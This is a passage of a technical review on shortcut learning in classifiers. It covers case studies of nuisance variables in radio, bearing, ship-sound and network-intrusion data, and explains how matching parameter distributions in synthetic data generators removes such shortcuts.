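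Older work on radio fingerprinting found a similar dependence on the day of recording. A radio fingerprint is the small distortion that a transmitter's imperfect hardware adds to its signal. The signal also changes along its path to the receiver, called the channel, which includes any reflections. *Deep Complex Networks for Protocol-Agnostic Radio Frequency Device Fingerprinting in the Wild* (2019) trained networks on one day's signals and tested them on another day's. The best network identified the right device 10% of the time, and the others did no better than guessing. Training on two days raised the best result to 21%. In *Can You Fix My Neural Network?* (2021), a network recognised one device every time on the training day but only 15% of the time the next day.

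The channel is the likely cause, although other conditions could also have changed overnight. *Comprehensive RF Dataset Collection and Release* (2022) describes a data set staged so that location could not identify the device. In one outdoor experiment, every device sent the same message from the same spot, five metres from the receiver, on five consecutive days.

### Vibration from individual bearings

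Bearings support the turning shafts of motors and other machines. Classifiers use accelerometer recordings of their vibration to identify the kind of damage, such as a fault in the inner or outer ring. Researchers often record each bearing many times on a laboratory rig, so a network can memorise which bearing has which fault.

A lower score on new bearings doesn't prove that this has happened, because holding out bearings leaves fewer to train on, which could lower the score by itself. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) ruled out this explanation by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test set. Their clearest results come from 17 bearings at Paderborn University, six healthy and eleven with faults that had developed in accelerated lifetime tests. The data include 20 measurements of each bearing in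 each of four operating conditions, which differ in settings such as speed and load.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), averaged over the fault types. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a higher fault score to a random segment with the fault than to a random segment without it, so guessing gives 50%.

| Source of the test segments | Raw signal | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
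|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 54.3% | 61.3% | 77.0% |
| Training bearings in a new operating condition | 86.9% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| Training bearings in the same condition, measured again | 98.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Final quarter of the training recordings | 98.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The networks had largely learned to recognise individual bearings. Even testing them in a new operating condition hid most of the problem. Leakage also hid which input works best. All three inputs looked nearly perfect on repeated measurements of familiar bearings, but on new bearings the envelope spectrum, which brings out how often the impacts from a damaged part repeat, was 23 points better than the raw signal.

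Recognising the bearing helped much less in a University of Ottawa data set of 20 bearings, each recorded when healthy and at two stages of a fault. When Vieira and colleagues replaced some of the test signals with severe-fault signals from training bearings, AUROC rose by only 3.0 to 6.4 points. One likely reason is that each bearing appears as both healthy and faulty, so its identity does not determine the label. The increase may also be small because only part of the test set came from bearings used in training. When the test segments came from the last fifth of the training recordings, the networks again scored almost 100%.

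Vieira and colleagues also checked how 18 papers from 2025 had split their bearing data. Eight used a random split, nine split by a condition such as load, and one did not describe its split. All 17 papers that described a split reported results above 97%.

### Underwater sound from individual ships

A ship-type classifier uses the noise of passing ships, recorded by a hydrophone, or underwater microphone. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) tested three data sets recorded from ordinary traffic in the Strait of Georgia, off western Canada. The nuisance variable was the individual ship. They trained the same kind of network on a random split and on one that kept all the recordings of each ship together.

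| Data set | Ships | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, no ship in both training and test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip (4 classes) | 265 | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD (5 classes) | 93 | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip (5 classes) | 3,175 | 82.6% | 66.5% |

VTUAD's drop is probably the largest because its random split scattered short clips, so clips from the same passage of a ship could fall on both sides of the split. DeepShip's random split kept the longer audio files whole. Its 12-point drop therefore probably comes from having different recordings of the same ship on both sides, which means that keeping each recording together is not enough. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) uses a split that keeps recordings together for DeepShip, which has 609 usable recordings of 265 ships. The processed clips from ShipsEar, another set of ship recordings, lack the identifiers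 needed to check whether even the recordings are separate.

Hashemi and colleagues retrained the network for each split, so some of the loss could come from having fewer ships to train on. This effect appears small in UniqueShip, where they found that doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.6 points. Holding out a fifth of the ships should therefore lower accuracy by less than one point, but the measured drop was 16 points. VTUAD has only five tankers, so removing one from the training set could have a larger effect.

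All three data sets come from the same area, so these results cannot show whether a network recognises the location. They do not separate the effect of the ship from that of the background noise either, because Hashemi and colleagues also kept all the background recordings from one day together.

The season may be another nuisance variable. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that a network scored higher on DeepShip when researchers assigned whole recordings to data splits at random rather than by time. The random split also reduced the effect of the season, but the network trained on it did worse on two other underwater sound datasets.

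### Traces of the test set-up in network traffic

An intrusion detector classifies network traffic as normal or an attack. Real traffic is hard to publish for privacy reasons, so researchers often use simulated traffic instead. For a 1999 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated several weeks of traffic and attacks. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) reported that many attack packets had a time-to-live value one lower than that of normal packets. Time-to-live is a counter that falls by one at each step through the network. Mahoney and Chan believed the values differed because separate machines had generated the attacks and the normal traffic.

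They then wrote a detector that was far too simple to work on a real network. It read one byte of each packet requesting a new connection and raised an alarm if that byte's value did not appear in the normal training traffic. When it read the third byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the original evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed for.

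When Mahoney and Chan mixed traffic from a real university server into the simulated data, the same detector found no attacks. A version that read the time-to-live value dropped from 24 detections to 5, and its false alarms rose from 4 to 43. Normal traffic in the simulation came from only 29 outside addresses, compared with 24,924 on the real server, so an unfamiliar address was a good sign of an attack only in the simulation.

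Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, describe a similar time-to-live difference in UNSW-NB15, a data set in which different machines generated the normal traffic and the attacks. They removed suspect measurements in three steps and tested on traffic from a second network after each step. F1 on the original network stayed at about 0.997. On the second network, it was 0.05 after they removed time-to-live, 0.03 after they also removed packet lengths, and 0.81 after they removed three more measurements. Measurements other than time-to-live were therefore also lowering performance on the second network, which could not be detected from the scores on the original network. Atif and Ali chose the final set of measurements by its score on the second network, so 0.81 is probably an overestimate.

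The time of recording can be a shortcut too. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined 3.6 million traffic records from a test bed of internet-connected devices. The data set's creators had recorded normal traffic first and then one type of attack after another. Roy and Minu put each recording session with attacks entirely in either the training set or the test set. A method based on decision trees reached a macro-F1 of 92.6% using only traffic behaviour, such as packet sizes and delays, and 99.3% with timestamps added. A linear classifier stayed at 90.6% because, unlike a tree, it cannot combine thresholds to pick out several separate periods of time.

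Separating the training and test sessions did not expose this shortcut, because both sets of sessions for each attack came from the same period. In use, every timestamp would be later than those in the training data. Roy and Minu did not test the detectors on attacks from another period, so their results show that the trees used the timestamps but not how badly they would fail if timestamps no longer predicted attacks.

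In the same data, one machine produced 99.5% of the attack records, excluding attacks that intercept traffic between other devices. Yet removing all the device addresses changed the tree method's score by only 0.3 points. The method may have got the same information from port numbers and protocol details, but a strong correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier depends on it.

The same caution applies to Car-Hacking, a popular data set for developing intrusion detectors for cars. Its normal traffic comes from a car being driven and its attacks from a stationary one, as Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) point out in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*. *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data* (2020) had already confirmed this by decoding the car's own signals. A detector could therefore learn to treat being stationary as a sign of attack. One method that Koltai and colleagues tested had a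 balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on attacks and on normal traffic) of 98.8% on this set and 57.8% on another, ROAD. The attacks in the two sets also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the car being stationary.

### Which nuisance variables recur, and which splits hide them

| Signal | How the data were made | Tied to the label | Splits that hid the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
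| Drone radio | Staged with real drones | Recording session | Random split of segments |
| Bearing vibration | Laboratory rig | Individual bearing | Split within recordings, by repetition or by operating condition |
| Ship sound | Recorded in use | Individual ship, possibly with background noise | Random split of clips or of longer audio files |
| Network traffic, 1999 | Simulated | Source machine and range of addresses | Split by week |
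| Network traffic, 2026 | Staged test bed | Time of recording | Split by session |

These classifiers most often learned the identity of the device and the recording session. Background level, which matters in radar images of vehicles, may help a classifier recognise a session, but none of these experiments varied it separately.

A random split can hide all of these shortcuts, and the test that exposes them depends on how the recording conditions became linked to the labels. A classifier that has memorised individual bearings or ships fails on new ones, so holding some out is enough. In the network traffic data, the link came from the way the researchers produced all the attacks, and it was the same in the training and test sets. A faulty generator setting would have the same effect. Exposing the link required traffic from another source or the removal of the suspect measurement.

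The class that means "nothing is wrong" or "nothing is there" often comes from the fewest recording sessions. DroneRF has one recording without a drone, and the widely used Case Western Reserve University bearing data set has one pair of healthy bearings. When whole drone recordings were held out, the AUROC of Shulman's drone detector fell only from 98.5% to 97.8%. But segments of the single background recording were still in both the training and test sets, so the detector could have been recognising that recording instead of the absence of a drone.

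## How do matched parameter distributions remove a shortcut?

A developer using a generator can draw its settings from the same distributions for every class. The settings then carry no information about the label, so a classifier gains nothing by using them to predict the class. People who collect measured data mostly have to accept whatever links they find between nuisance variables and labels.

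### The matching condition

Let z be one complete setting of the nuisance parameters, such as a particular sun height, camera distance and amount of haze. The distributions match when

p(z | y) = p(z)

for every class y and every setting z. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | z) = p(z | y) p(y) / p(z) = p(y)

Someone who knew the whole setting but had not seen the vehicle could therefore do no better than guess the most common class every time. A classifier that used only features determined by the setting, such as the brightness of the sky, could do no better either.

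If the developer in the haze example puts half the trucks and half the cars in haze, the contribution of haze to the log-odds falls from 2.9 to ln(0.50/0.50) = 0. Only the 2.2 from shape remains, so the best classifier follows shape in every image. Its accuracy is 90% whether haze in deployment is unrelated to the class, linked to it as before, or linked to it in reverse. The haze rule was 95% accurate while the old link held, so matching lowers accuracy by five points if that link would have lasted.

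The common share does not have to be half. Haze in 20% of trucks and 20% of cars also contributes nothing. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, two years before their work on margins, defined the matched version of a data set as

p⊥(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) p(z) p(y)

where x is the image. To sample from it, one draws the label and the setting separately and then produces an image from the two. Their results hold for any p(z) that gives some probability to every value that can occur. With measured data, they have to estimate this distribution, either by re-weighting the images or by training a generative model. A renderer samples from it directly, because producing an image from a label and a setting is what a renderer does.

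Trained networks do not always behave like the best possible classifier, but matching also changes which weights lower the training loss. Suppose shape gives every image a margin of 2.2, and the network then gives haze a weight of 1 as evidence for "truck". Among hazy images, the margin rises to 3.2 for trucks and falls to 1.2 for cars. The cross-entropy loss falls from 0.105 to 0.040 on the trucks but rises to 0.263 on the cars, so with equal numbers of each, the average rises to 0.152. Because the loss curve gets steeper as the margin shrinks, the loss always rises more for one class than it falls for the other, and standard training pushes the weight back towards zero.

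Matching also simplifies the measure of shortcut bias that Hermann and colleagues use. If a developer matched the shortcut's distribution across classes in data like theirs, no reliance on the shortcut would be statistically justified. Any remaining reliance would come from the network or from chance imbalances in the sample.

### Why parameters have to match jointly

A developer might check each parameter separately and find nothing wrong. Suppose a data set has 1,000 trucks and 1,000 cars in these combinations:

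| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| High sun | 500 trucks | 500 cars |
| Low sun | 500 cars | 500 trucks |

Half the trucks and half the cars appear under a high sun, and half of each are near the camera. Neither parameter predicts the class on its own, but together they predict it perfectly.

The same pattern occurs in text. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a toy training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once in each class, yet a model can classify all four phrases correctly by memorising pairs of words. It would then misread "not very good" as positive, because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

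Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue against balancing too much. If a developer balances every pair of words as well, by adding each phrase again with the opposite label, nothing is left to learn. They conclude that for language there may be no suitable level between too little and too much balancing. The objection is weaker for a generator, because a renderer keeps the vehicle model separate from the sun and the camera, whereas the words in a sentence that could serve as shortcuts also carry its meaning. The developer can therefore balance every combination of sun, distance and haze without changing the vehicle's shape.

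The objection does apply where a parameter belongs to both the nuisance and the object. Trucks are longer than cars, so length is a fair cue, but a vehicle's length in pixels also depends on its distance. The matching condition doesn't determine which of these to match, so the developer has to decide.

Balancing one known variable may also leave correlated variables unbalanced. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced real photographs so that each label occurred equally often with men and women. Their models still amplified the association between label and gender as much as models trained on unbalanced data, possibly because the photographs of men and women also differed in ways that had not been balanced.

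### How to build a matched data set

Checking every combination after the fact soon becomes impossible. Ten parameters with four values each have 1,048,576 combinations, more than most data sets have images. It is easier to build the match in:

1. List every parameter that can change the image without changing the vehicle, including defaults, noise, cropping and anything else that happens after rendering.
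2. Draw one full setting of all these parameters, without reference to any class.
3. Render every class under that setting. If the scene fails for one class, discard it for all of them.
4. Put the whole set of images into training or into testing, never some into each.
5. Log every value the generator drew, along with the random seeds and the settings it discarded.
6. Compare the finished images across classes, using measurements such as background brightness, noise and sharpness.

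After step 3, every setting appears equally often in every class, so the joint distribution of the parameters is the same across classes, however many parameters there are. The match is exact in the data set, not just on average.

Vehicle models need separate attention because they differ between classes by design. If truck and car models come from different suppliers, rendering them in the same sunlight does not remove the differences between suppliers, so the developer needs models from the same sources, in the same proportions, for every class.

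The units used to set a parameter also matter. If the camera distance is 40 metres for both vehicles, a 12-metre truck appears three times as long as a 4-metre car. If the distance is ten vehicle lengths, the two look equally long, but the truck is 120 metres away and the car 40, so the truck has more haze in front of it and coarser ground around it. Metres are usually the better choice for a simulated scene that has to obey perspective, because the remaining difference then comes from the vehicle.

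A composite image makes that choice unnecessary. For *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) built NORB, an early data set of this kind, from photographs. They put 50 toys on a turntable, ten each of trucks, cars, airplanes, human figures and four-legged animals, and photographed every toy from 9 elevations and 36 directions under 6 lighting conditions. Every class therefore appeared in all the same combinations of viewpoint and lighting. They painted all the toys the same green and used greyscale images, so that neither colour nor texture could indicate the class.

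Size could still reveal a toy's category, because most of the airplanes were larger than most of the human figures. LeCun and colleagues therefore scaled every toy so that its largest dimension was 80 pixels before pasting it, with its shadow, onto a background of fixed size. Scaling the toy before pasting it left the scale of the background unchanged, which avoided the cropping problem described earlier. A convolutional network tested on toys it had not seen had an error rate of 6.6% on plain backgrounds and 16.7% on cluttered ones. There was no unmatched version for comparison, so these figures do not measure the benefit of matching.

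### Keeping the match in every split

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Suppose a script renders one truck and one car under each setting, then randomly assigns 70% of the individual images to training. For 70% of the test images, the other image from the same setting is in the training set with the opposite label. A network that recognises the background would misclassify these images, so the test score would be too low. This is the reverse of the drone and bearing results, where segments that shared a background also shared a label.

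Matching a parameter across the whole data set can even produce a score of zero. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) show this in *The Same Analysis Approach* with an invented brain-imaging experiment. Each of four runs measures conditions A and B once, with A first in two runs and B first in the other two. The first measurement in a run is always 10 and the second is always 20, regardless of condition, so both conditions average 15.

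If we hold out a run in which A came first and train on the other three, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the training set, so the classifier learns that a high value means A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. Accuracy is 0% instead of 50% whichever run we hold out. This happens because the order was balanced across the four runs but not within the training and test sets.

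Choosing the order at random for each run does not solve this in an experiment this small. Görgen and colleagues found that accuracy was 0% in three eighths of the possible designs, 75% in half of them and 100% in the remaining eighth. The average is 50%, but no single design gives that result. Holding out one run of each order together gives 50% every time. Each set of vehicle images rendered under shared settings contains every class, so any group of whole sets is automatically matched.

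### Checking the images as well as the log

Görgen and colleagues recommend running the main analysis on the design variables alone. For a generated data set, this means training a classifier on the logged settings without the images. If it beats chance on held-out data, the distributions of settings differ between classes. The classifier should be able to combine parameters, since a linear one would miss the mismatch in the sun-and-distance example.

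The logged parameters can match across classes even when the images differ. The radar simulator described earlier would log the same noise ratio for both classes, although the noise itself is ten times as strong around a truck. Only measuring the ground pixels would reveal the difference.

This comparison has to cover spread as well as averages. Görgen and colleagues tried to tell left from right button presses in real brain scans, with 12 left presses and 3 right ones in each run, so the estimates for right presses were noisier. A linear classifier appeared to find information across much of the brain within two seconds of the press, before the blood-flow signal could have responded. Using 12 presses of each kind removed the significant early clusters. Similarly, a developer who compares only the mean brightness of backgrounds could miss a difference in spread.

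### Independent draws and domain randomisation

Most generators draw new settings for each image instead of reusing them across classes. This also satisfies p(z | y) = p(z) if the draw does not depend on the class. *A New Benchmark* (2023) describes such a pipeline, which picks a 3D model from a class, then draws the light, camera position, materials and background photograph at random.

When there are many scenes, drawing settings independently for each one works nearly as well as sharing settings between classes. If each of 1,000 truck scenes and 1,000 car scenes has an even chance of haze, the hazy share typically differs between the classes by about two percentage points. With only ten scenes per class, the typical difference is 22 points, and in about one data set in nine, the counts differ by four or more (for example, seven hazy truck scenes and three hazy car scenes). Rendering each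 scene from hundreds of directions adds images but does not reduce this imbalance. Shared settings are therefore most useful when scenes are expensive to make and there are few of them.

The random draws in that pipeline are an example of domain randomisation, which varies the lighting, textures, viewpoint and background of synthetic images over wide ranges so that a network learns to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Wide ranges can still differ between classes. In the earlier example, trucks appeared at 60 to 200 metres and cars at 20 to 120 metres, and distance alone gave 79% accuracy. If the developer halves each lower limit and doubles each upper one, trucks range from 30 to 400 metres and cars from 10 to 240. Guessing "truck" beyond 240 metres and "car" otherwise is still right 72% of the time.

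Some published pipelines draw parameters from ranges that depend on the object's class. *SchemaPose* (2026) varies the scale and pose of each object "within category-consistent limits". It trains a network to estimate an object's position and orientation, and realistic limits may be sensible for that task. In training data for a classifier, the same limits could let the classifier predict the class from the pose.

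The generator in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) places synthetic cars among floating geometric shapes and applies random textures to both. This matches an important cue, texture, between the cars and the shapes. An odd texture is therefore not evidence of a car, though it would be if only the cars had random textures.

Some developers keep the link on purpose. In *Structured Domain Randomization* (2018), Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues place cars and other objects according to the structure of a scene, so that a detector can use the surroundings. Their car detector, trained only on these synthetic images, did better on KITTI, a set of real driving photographs, than detectors trained with ordinary domain randomisation. Context helps when vehicles are in their usual places, but a safety-critical system must also recognise vehicles in unusual places. This is the same trade-off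 as the five points lost in the haze example.

Giving a nuisance parameter the same constant value in every class also satisfies the matching condition. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) describes rendering every object in a plain material against one unchanging background, so that neither correlates with the category. This works as a control in an experiment, but it would be a poor choice of training data for a vehicle classifier, because the network would never learn to recognise a vehicle against any other background.

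### Discarding and re-weighting samples

Parameter distributions that match when drawn can stop matching once some samples are rejected. *PoseGAM* (2025) tests camera poses until more than 30% of the object's vertices fall inside the picture, and it also discards generated images in which the object runs over the edge. These limits are the same for every object, but a long object will fail them more often at close range.

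Discarding a setting for all classes when any class is rejected prevents this. In the earlier example, rejection left 17% of the trucks and 44% of the cars in narrow streets. If a car fits wherever a truck does, and the script keeps a street only when both fit, 17% of each class ends up in narrow streets. This leaves fewer cars in narrow streets, which the developer can offset by drawing such streets more often.

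A developer with a finished, unmatched data set can instead discard images until the groups are equal, but this can remove most of the data, as in the highway and town example. *When More is Less* (2023) examined the same remedy in measured hospital data, where a model could use the hospital to predict the disease because the disease was more common in one hospital than in another. Balancing the prevalence often improved worst-group performance, but in many cases training on a single hospital was still better. Balancing helped more consistently when the experimenters held the size of the training set fixed, which suggests that losing data was part of the reason it did not always help.

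Re-weighting keeps every image but counts some more than others. Puli and colleagues give each image the weight

w = p(y) / p(y | z)

where p(y | z) is the class's share among training images with that nuisance value. A truck in haze gets 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 and a truck in clear air gets 0.5/0.05 = 10. All four groups then have the same total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 2,000 images with the original haze proportions are worth only about 380 equally weighted ones, because half the total weight rests on 100 images. If there were no trucks in clear air at all, no weight could replace them.

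Both repairs also require the nuisance variable's value for each image. A generator can log this value, but someone has to label it in measured data. A developer who has the generator and the budget to run it again should usually render the missing images instead of using either repair.

### A worked example from a student rover

*Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (Sultan, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small benchmark that follows most of the procedure. It comes from a student team preparing for a NASA competition in which a rover must photograph boards marked with a red circle, a blue square or a green triangle. The classifier must name the marker or report no valid target. All the images are synthetic.

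Their program generated 600 scenes and rendered each one four times, once for every label, to make 2,400 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The four images of a scene share the same nuisance parameters, including the board's rotation, the exposure, the blur and the noise. The team split the data by scene, with 300 scenes for training, 100 for validation and 100 for each of two test sets. They also recorded the exact parameters of every image.

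Two further choices remove cues that shared settings would have left in. The competition's dimensions give the square an area of 144 square inches, the circle 113 and the triangle 83, so a classifier could have told the markers apart by counting coloured pixels. Sultan and colleagues gave the shapes equal area before applying perspective. The "no target" images include blank boards and markers with the wrong combination of colour and shape, such as a blue circle. Without these mismatched markers, every coloured marker in the training data would have been a valid target.

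One experiment compared hand-written rules for colour and geometry with two linear classifiers. One classifier used a colour histogram, which records how much of each colour an image contains, and the other also used edge directions. The first test set drew its settings from the same ranges as the training set, and the second used new background patterns, larger rotations, stronger colour changes and more blur and noise.

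| Method | Accuracy, same ranges | Accuracy, shifted ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written colour and geometry rules | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| Colour histogram | 82.0% | 61.8% |
| Colour histogram and edge directions | 82.0% | 48.5% |

Each learned classifier rejected only 34 of the 100 "no target" images in the first test set. Their overall accuracy was 82%, so each must have classified 294 of the 300 valid targets correctly. We would expect this result from classifiers that rely mainly on colour, since a blue circle has the colour of a valid target.

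Colour is the one obvious cue the design leaves linked to the label. Every valid circle is red, every valid square blue and every valid triangle green. Each scene has three valid targets and at most one wrongly coloured marker, so a rule based only on colour would score at least 75%, and more if some of the boards were blank. The learned classifiers did little better than that. Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that the wrongly coloured markers reduce this shortcut without removing it, and that their results do not show that the classifiers recognise shape independently of colour.

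Rendering all nine combinations of colour and shape under each setting would fix this. Only one red marker in three would then be a valid target, so a classifier would have to check the shape as well. The six invalid combinations would outnumber the three valid ones, but the developer could correct for that by weighting the examples.

The benchmark is useful as a design but provides no evidence that the design works. Sultan and colleagues did not train the same classifiers on unmatched data, so how much the shared settings helped is unknown. They also did not test neural networks or real photographs.

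### What matching does not guarantee

In the second rover test, accuracy fell by 20 to 34 points even though all four labels had shared the same training settings. Several parameters changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the drop. But the settings did not predict the label in training, so using them as class cues would not have helped the classifiers. Matching removes this shortcut but does not make a classifier's output independent of the nuisance variable.

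Haze can also make vehicles harder to see. The shape rule scores 90% in every setting only if shape is equally reliable with and without haze. Suppose instead that shape indicates the right class 98% of the time in clear air and 82% of the time in haze. With half of each class in haze, the rule still averages 90% and haze still carries no information about the class. But accuracy would drop to 82% on a day when every vehicle is in haze.

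A classifier can also use a feature that mixes the label with the nuisance variable. Suppose that 12-metre trucks and 4-metre cars each appear at 40 metres half the time and at 120 metres the other half. Distance says nothing about the class, but apparent length does:

| | At 40 metres | At 120 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | long | medium |
| Car | medium | short |

A classifier that uses only apparent length correctly classifies all vehicles that look long or short but has to guess on the medium ones, so it scores 75%. If trucks are always at 120 metres and cars at 40 metres in deployment, every vehicle looks medium and the score falls to 50%. The classifier therefore still depends on how distance relates to class, even though the developer matched distance perfectly.

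Puli and colleagues identified this problem and showed that such a classifier can do worse than one that ignores the image altogether. Their way of recognising it is to ask whether knowing the nuisance variable would improve the prediction. Here it would, because a medium-length vehicle at 120 metres must be a truck. They therefore look for a summary of the image, r(x), for which the nuisance variable adds nothing:

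p⊥(y | r(x), z) = p⊥(y | r(x))

In this example, true length is such a summary. A classifier built on one provably never does worse, on a log-likelihood measure, than predicting from the class frequencies alone, however the link between the nuisance variable and the label changes. The proof assumes that the class frequencies stay the same and each combination of label and nuisance value produces the same kinds of image in use as in training.

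A network has to estimate distance to recover true length from a picture, so removing all trace of this nuisance variable from the network would be a mistake. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports a similar result in text classifiers. One spurious feature, the overlap in wording between two sentences, was at least as easy to extract from the model's internal representation after balancing and related corrections as it was before. The paper attributes this to the way such features combine with others to determine meaning. Finding haze or distance represented inside a network trained on matched data therefore does not prove that the network uses a shortcut.

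Counterfactual invariance, the strictest requirement, means that the output for a given input would stay the same if only the nuisance variable changed. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes this from whether a feature predicts the label. In a set of restaurant reviews, "pizza" may correlate with praise and "sushi" with complaints, even though swapping the words would not change whether a review is favourable. Matching would remove the correlation from the data, but it would not ensure that swapping the words leaves a model's output unchanged.

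Equal accuracy in every condition does not guarantee invariance. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 of 100 trucks in clear air and 90 of the same 100 trucks in haze. If none of the ten trucks it misses in haze are among the ten it misses in clear air, haze has changed the answer for 20 trucks without changing the accuracy. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) makes the general point that statistical independence between output and nuisance variable is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, partly because some values of the nuisance variable may be missing from the training data. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) adds that independence does not limit how far a model can be from invariant.

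This gap is hard to close with measured data because nobody can photograph the same moment with and without haze, but a renderer can produce both images. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) describes re-rendering the same synthetic views with a different light, floor or object colour while keeping the cameras, labels, splits and noise seeds identical. A developer who logged the settings in step 5 can re-render each truck in the same way and count how many of the classifier's answers change.

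## Has matching worked where it was tried?

Matching has usually reduced the damage when a link between a nuisance variable and the label breaks. But none of the trials below studied a safety-critical classifier, and most changed something else along with the distributions.

A fair trial of matching would use one generator to make two training sets of equal size. In one set, the nuisance variable would be linked to the label, and in the other it would have the same distribution in every class. The developer would train the same kind of network on each set and test both networks on data without that link.

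In two experiments described earlier, breaking the link in the synthetic images improved accuracy, but neither experiment isolates the effect of matching. Roder and Schweighofer's pasted backgrounds also changed how the training images looked, and Qraitem and colleagues then trained their networks on biased real photographs. In measured radar images, equalising the signal-to-clutter ratio weakened the clutter shortcut but did not remove it.

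### Changing only the strength of the link

*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) comes closest to a fair trial, although its networks predict a sound instead of a class. The data are entirely synthetic. Each sample is a list of 32 numbers that stands for a video and mixes one of eight events with one of eight appearances. The event and its distance determine the sound, and the appearance does not affect it. In training, the appearance matches the event with probability ρ and is random otherwise. In the test that breaks this link, the appearance is always random.

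| Strength of the link in training, ρ | Error, link intact | Error, link broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| 0.80 | 0.0012 | 0.0017 |
| 0.95 | 0.0011 | 0.0026 |
| 1.00 | 0.0010 | 0.1816 |

The table has no fully matched row, but breaking a link of 0.50 barely changes the error, so full matching could have added little. A link of 0.95 doubles the error, and a perfect link multiplies it by about 140.

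A link of 0.95 did far more harm in the haze example because a truck's shape was only 90% reliable there, so even the best classifier relied on haze. Here the event predicts the sound almost perfectly, and a network that has learned to recognise the event gains nothing from the appearance. How easily the network can recognise the event also matters. When Xu and colleagues kept the link perfect and varied the strength of the event's signal, breaking the link multiplied the error by 263 for the weakest signal and by only 2.7 for the strongest. Matching may therefore matter most for vehicles that are hard to recognise.

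More training removed the shortcut unless the link was perfect. At a link strength of 0.95, the error with the link broken fell from 0.0099 after 400 training steps to 0.0012 after 6,000, and at 0.99 it fell from 0.0519 to 0.0015. At 1.00 it rose from 0.1046 to 0.1320. Longer training may not help with a fixed data set. Xu and colleagues apparently generated new samples for every step, so longer training supplied new exceptions to the link. A network that sees the same few exceptions repeatedly could memorise them, as happened in Puli and colleagues' experiments.

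Xu and colleagues also repaired a perfectly linked training set by adding a copy of each sample with the same sound but a randomly chosen appearance. The error with the link broken fell from 0.1827 to 0.0012. Together, the originals and copies have a link strength of 0.50, and the error is almost the same as in the 0.50 row of the table. The repaired set is twice as large, but its size probably doesn't explain the improvement, since more training on perfectly linked data increased the error.

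Matching only some of the nuisance variables was much less dependable. When three variables each perfectly predicted the event, randomizing one raised the error from 0.160 to 0.171, and randomizing two raised it to 0.201. Randomizing all three reduced it to 0.0001. When each variable was linked to the event with a strength of only 0.8, randomizing just one cut the error from 0.0040 to 0.0005. A developer who matches sun height and haze may therefore gain nothing if camera distance still perfectly predicts the class.

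### Paired samples and learned image features

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) used pairs of samples that differ only in a nuisance variable. In its simulated task, an agent pushes a block and a network predicts what happens next. The network receives noisy positions and angles, along with nuisance values that correlate at 0.95 with how the agent touches the block. The test reverses this correlation. Training penalizes the network for changing its prediction when only the nuisance values change.

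In two training runs with different random seeds, the penalty reduced the error by 43.9% and 55.2% when the link was reversed, but raised it by 4.2% and 3.5% when the link was intact. Resani and Shi left a third seed out of their main result because they had used its test results to choose the strength of the penalty. Even with the penalty, reversing the link raised the error by 46% and 28%, so the shortcut did not disappear. The experiment also does not directly test matching, because the ordinary training samples kept their link.

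The penalty did not work as well on learned image features. In a version of the task with rendered images, the nuisance variable was a pattern around the border. The full method, which combines this penalty with others, had a 9.3% higher prediction error than ordinary training on the same images, including copies with the pattern swapped. Varying the pattern in the training data still helped, so the difficulty was with the penalty. In a preliminary run with one seed, adding the swapped copies reduced the error from 33.2 to 24.3 pixels.

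Resani and Shi studied the problem in a second simulator, where a robot finger pushes a block. Two directions in the 192-dimensional feature space accounted for about 99.8% of the physical error. A penalty that treats every direction alike can make the features more stable overall while making those two less accurate.

They also accidentally created a shortcut in that simulator. The label recorded whether changing the robot's first command affected the block's movement. Their program collected examples of each class separately, keeping only candidates from the class it needed. A classifier given only the starting positions and other sampling settings could then predict the label with an AUROC of 0.834.

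To fix this, Resani and Shi drew the settings first, ran the simulation and assigned the label from the outcome. They then balanced the classes within narrow ranges of starting distance, choosing from a pool of candidates twelve times as large as they needed. The same check then gave 0.50, no better than guessing, so the balancing had removed the link between the settings and the label. They discarded their results from the faulty version, so there is no comparison of networks trained on the two versions.

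### File format in detectors of generated images

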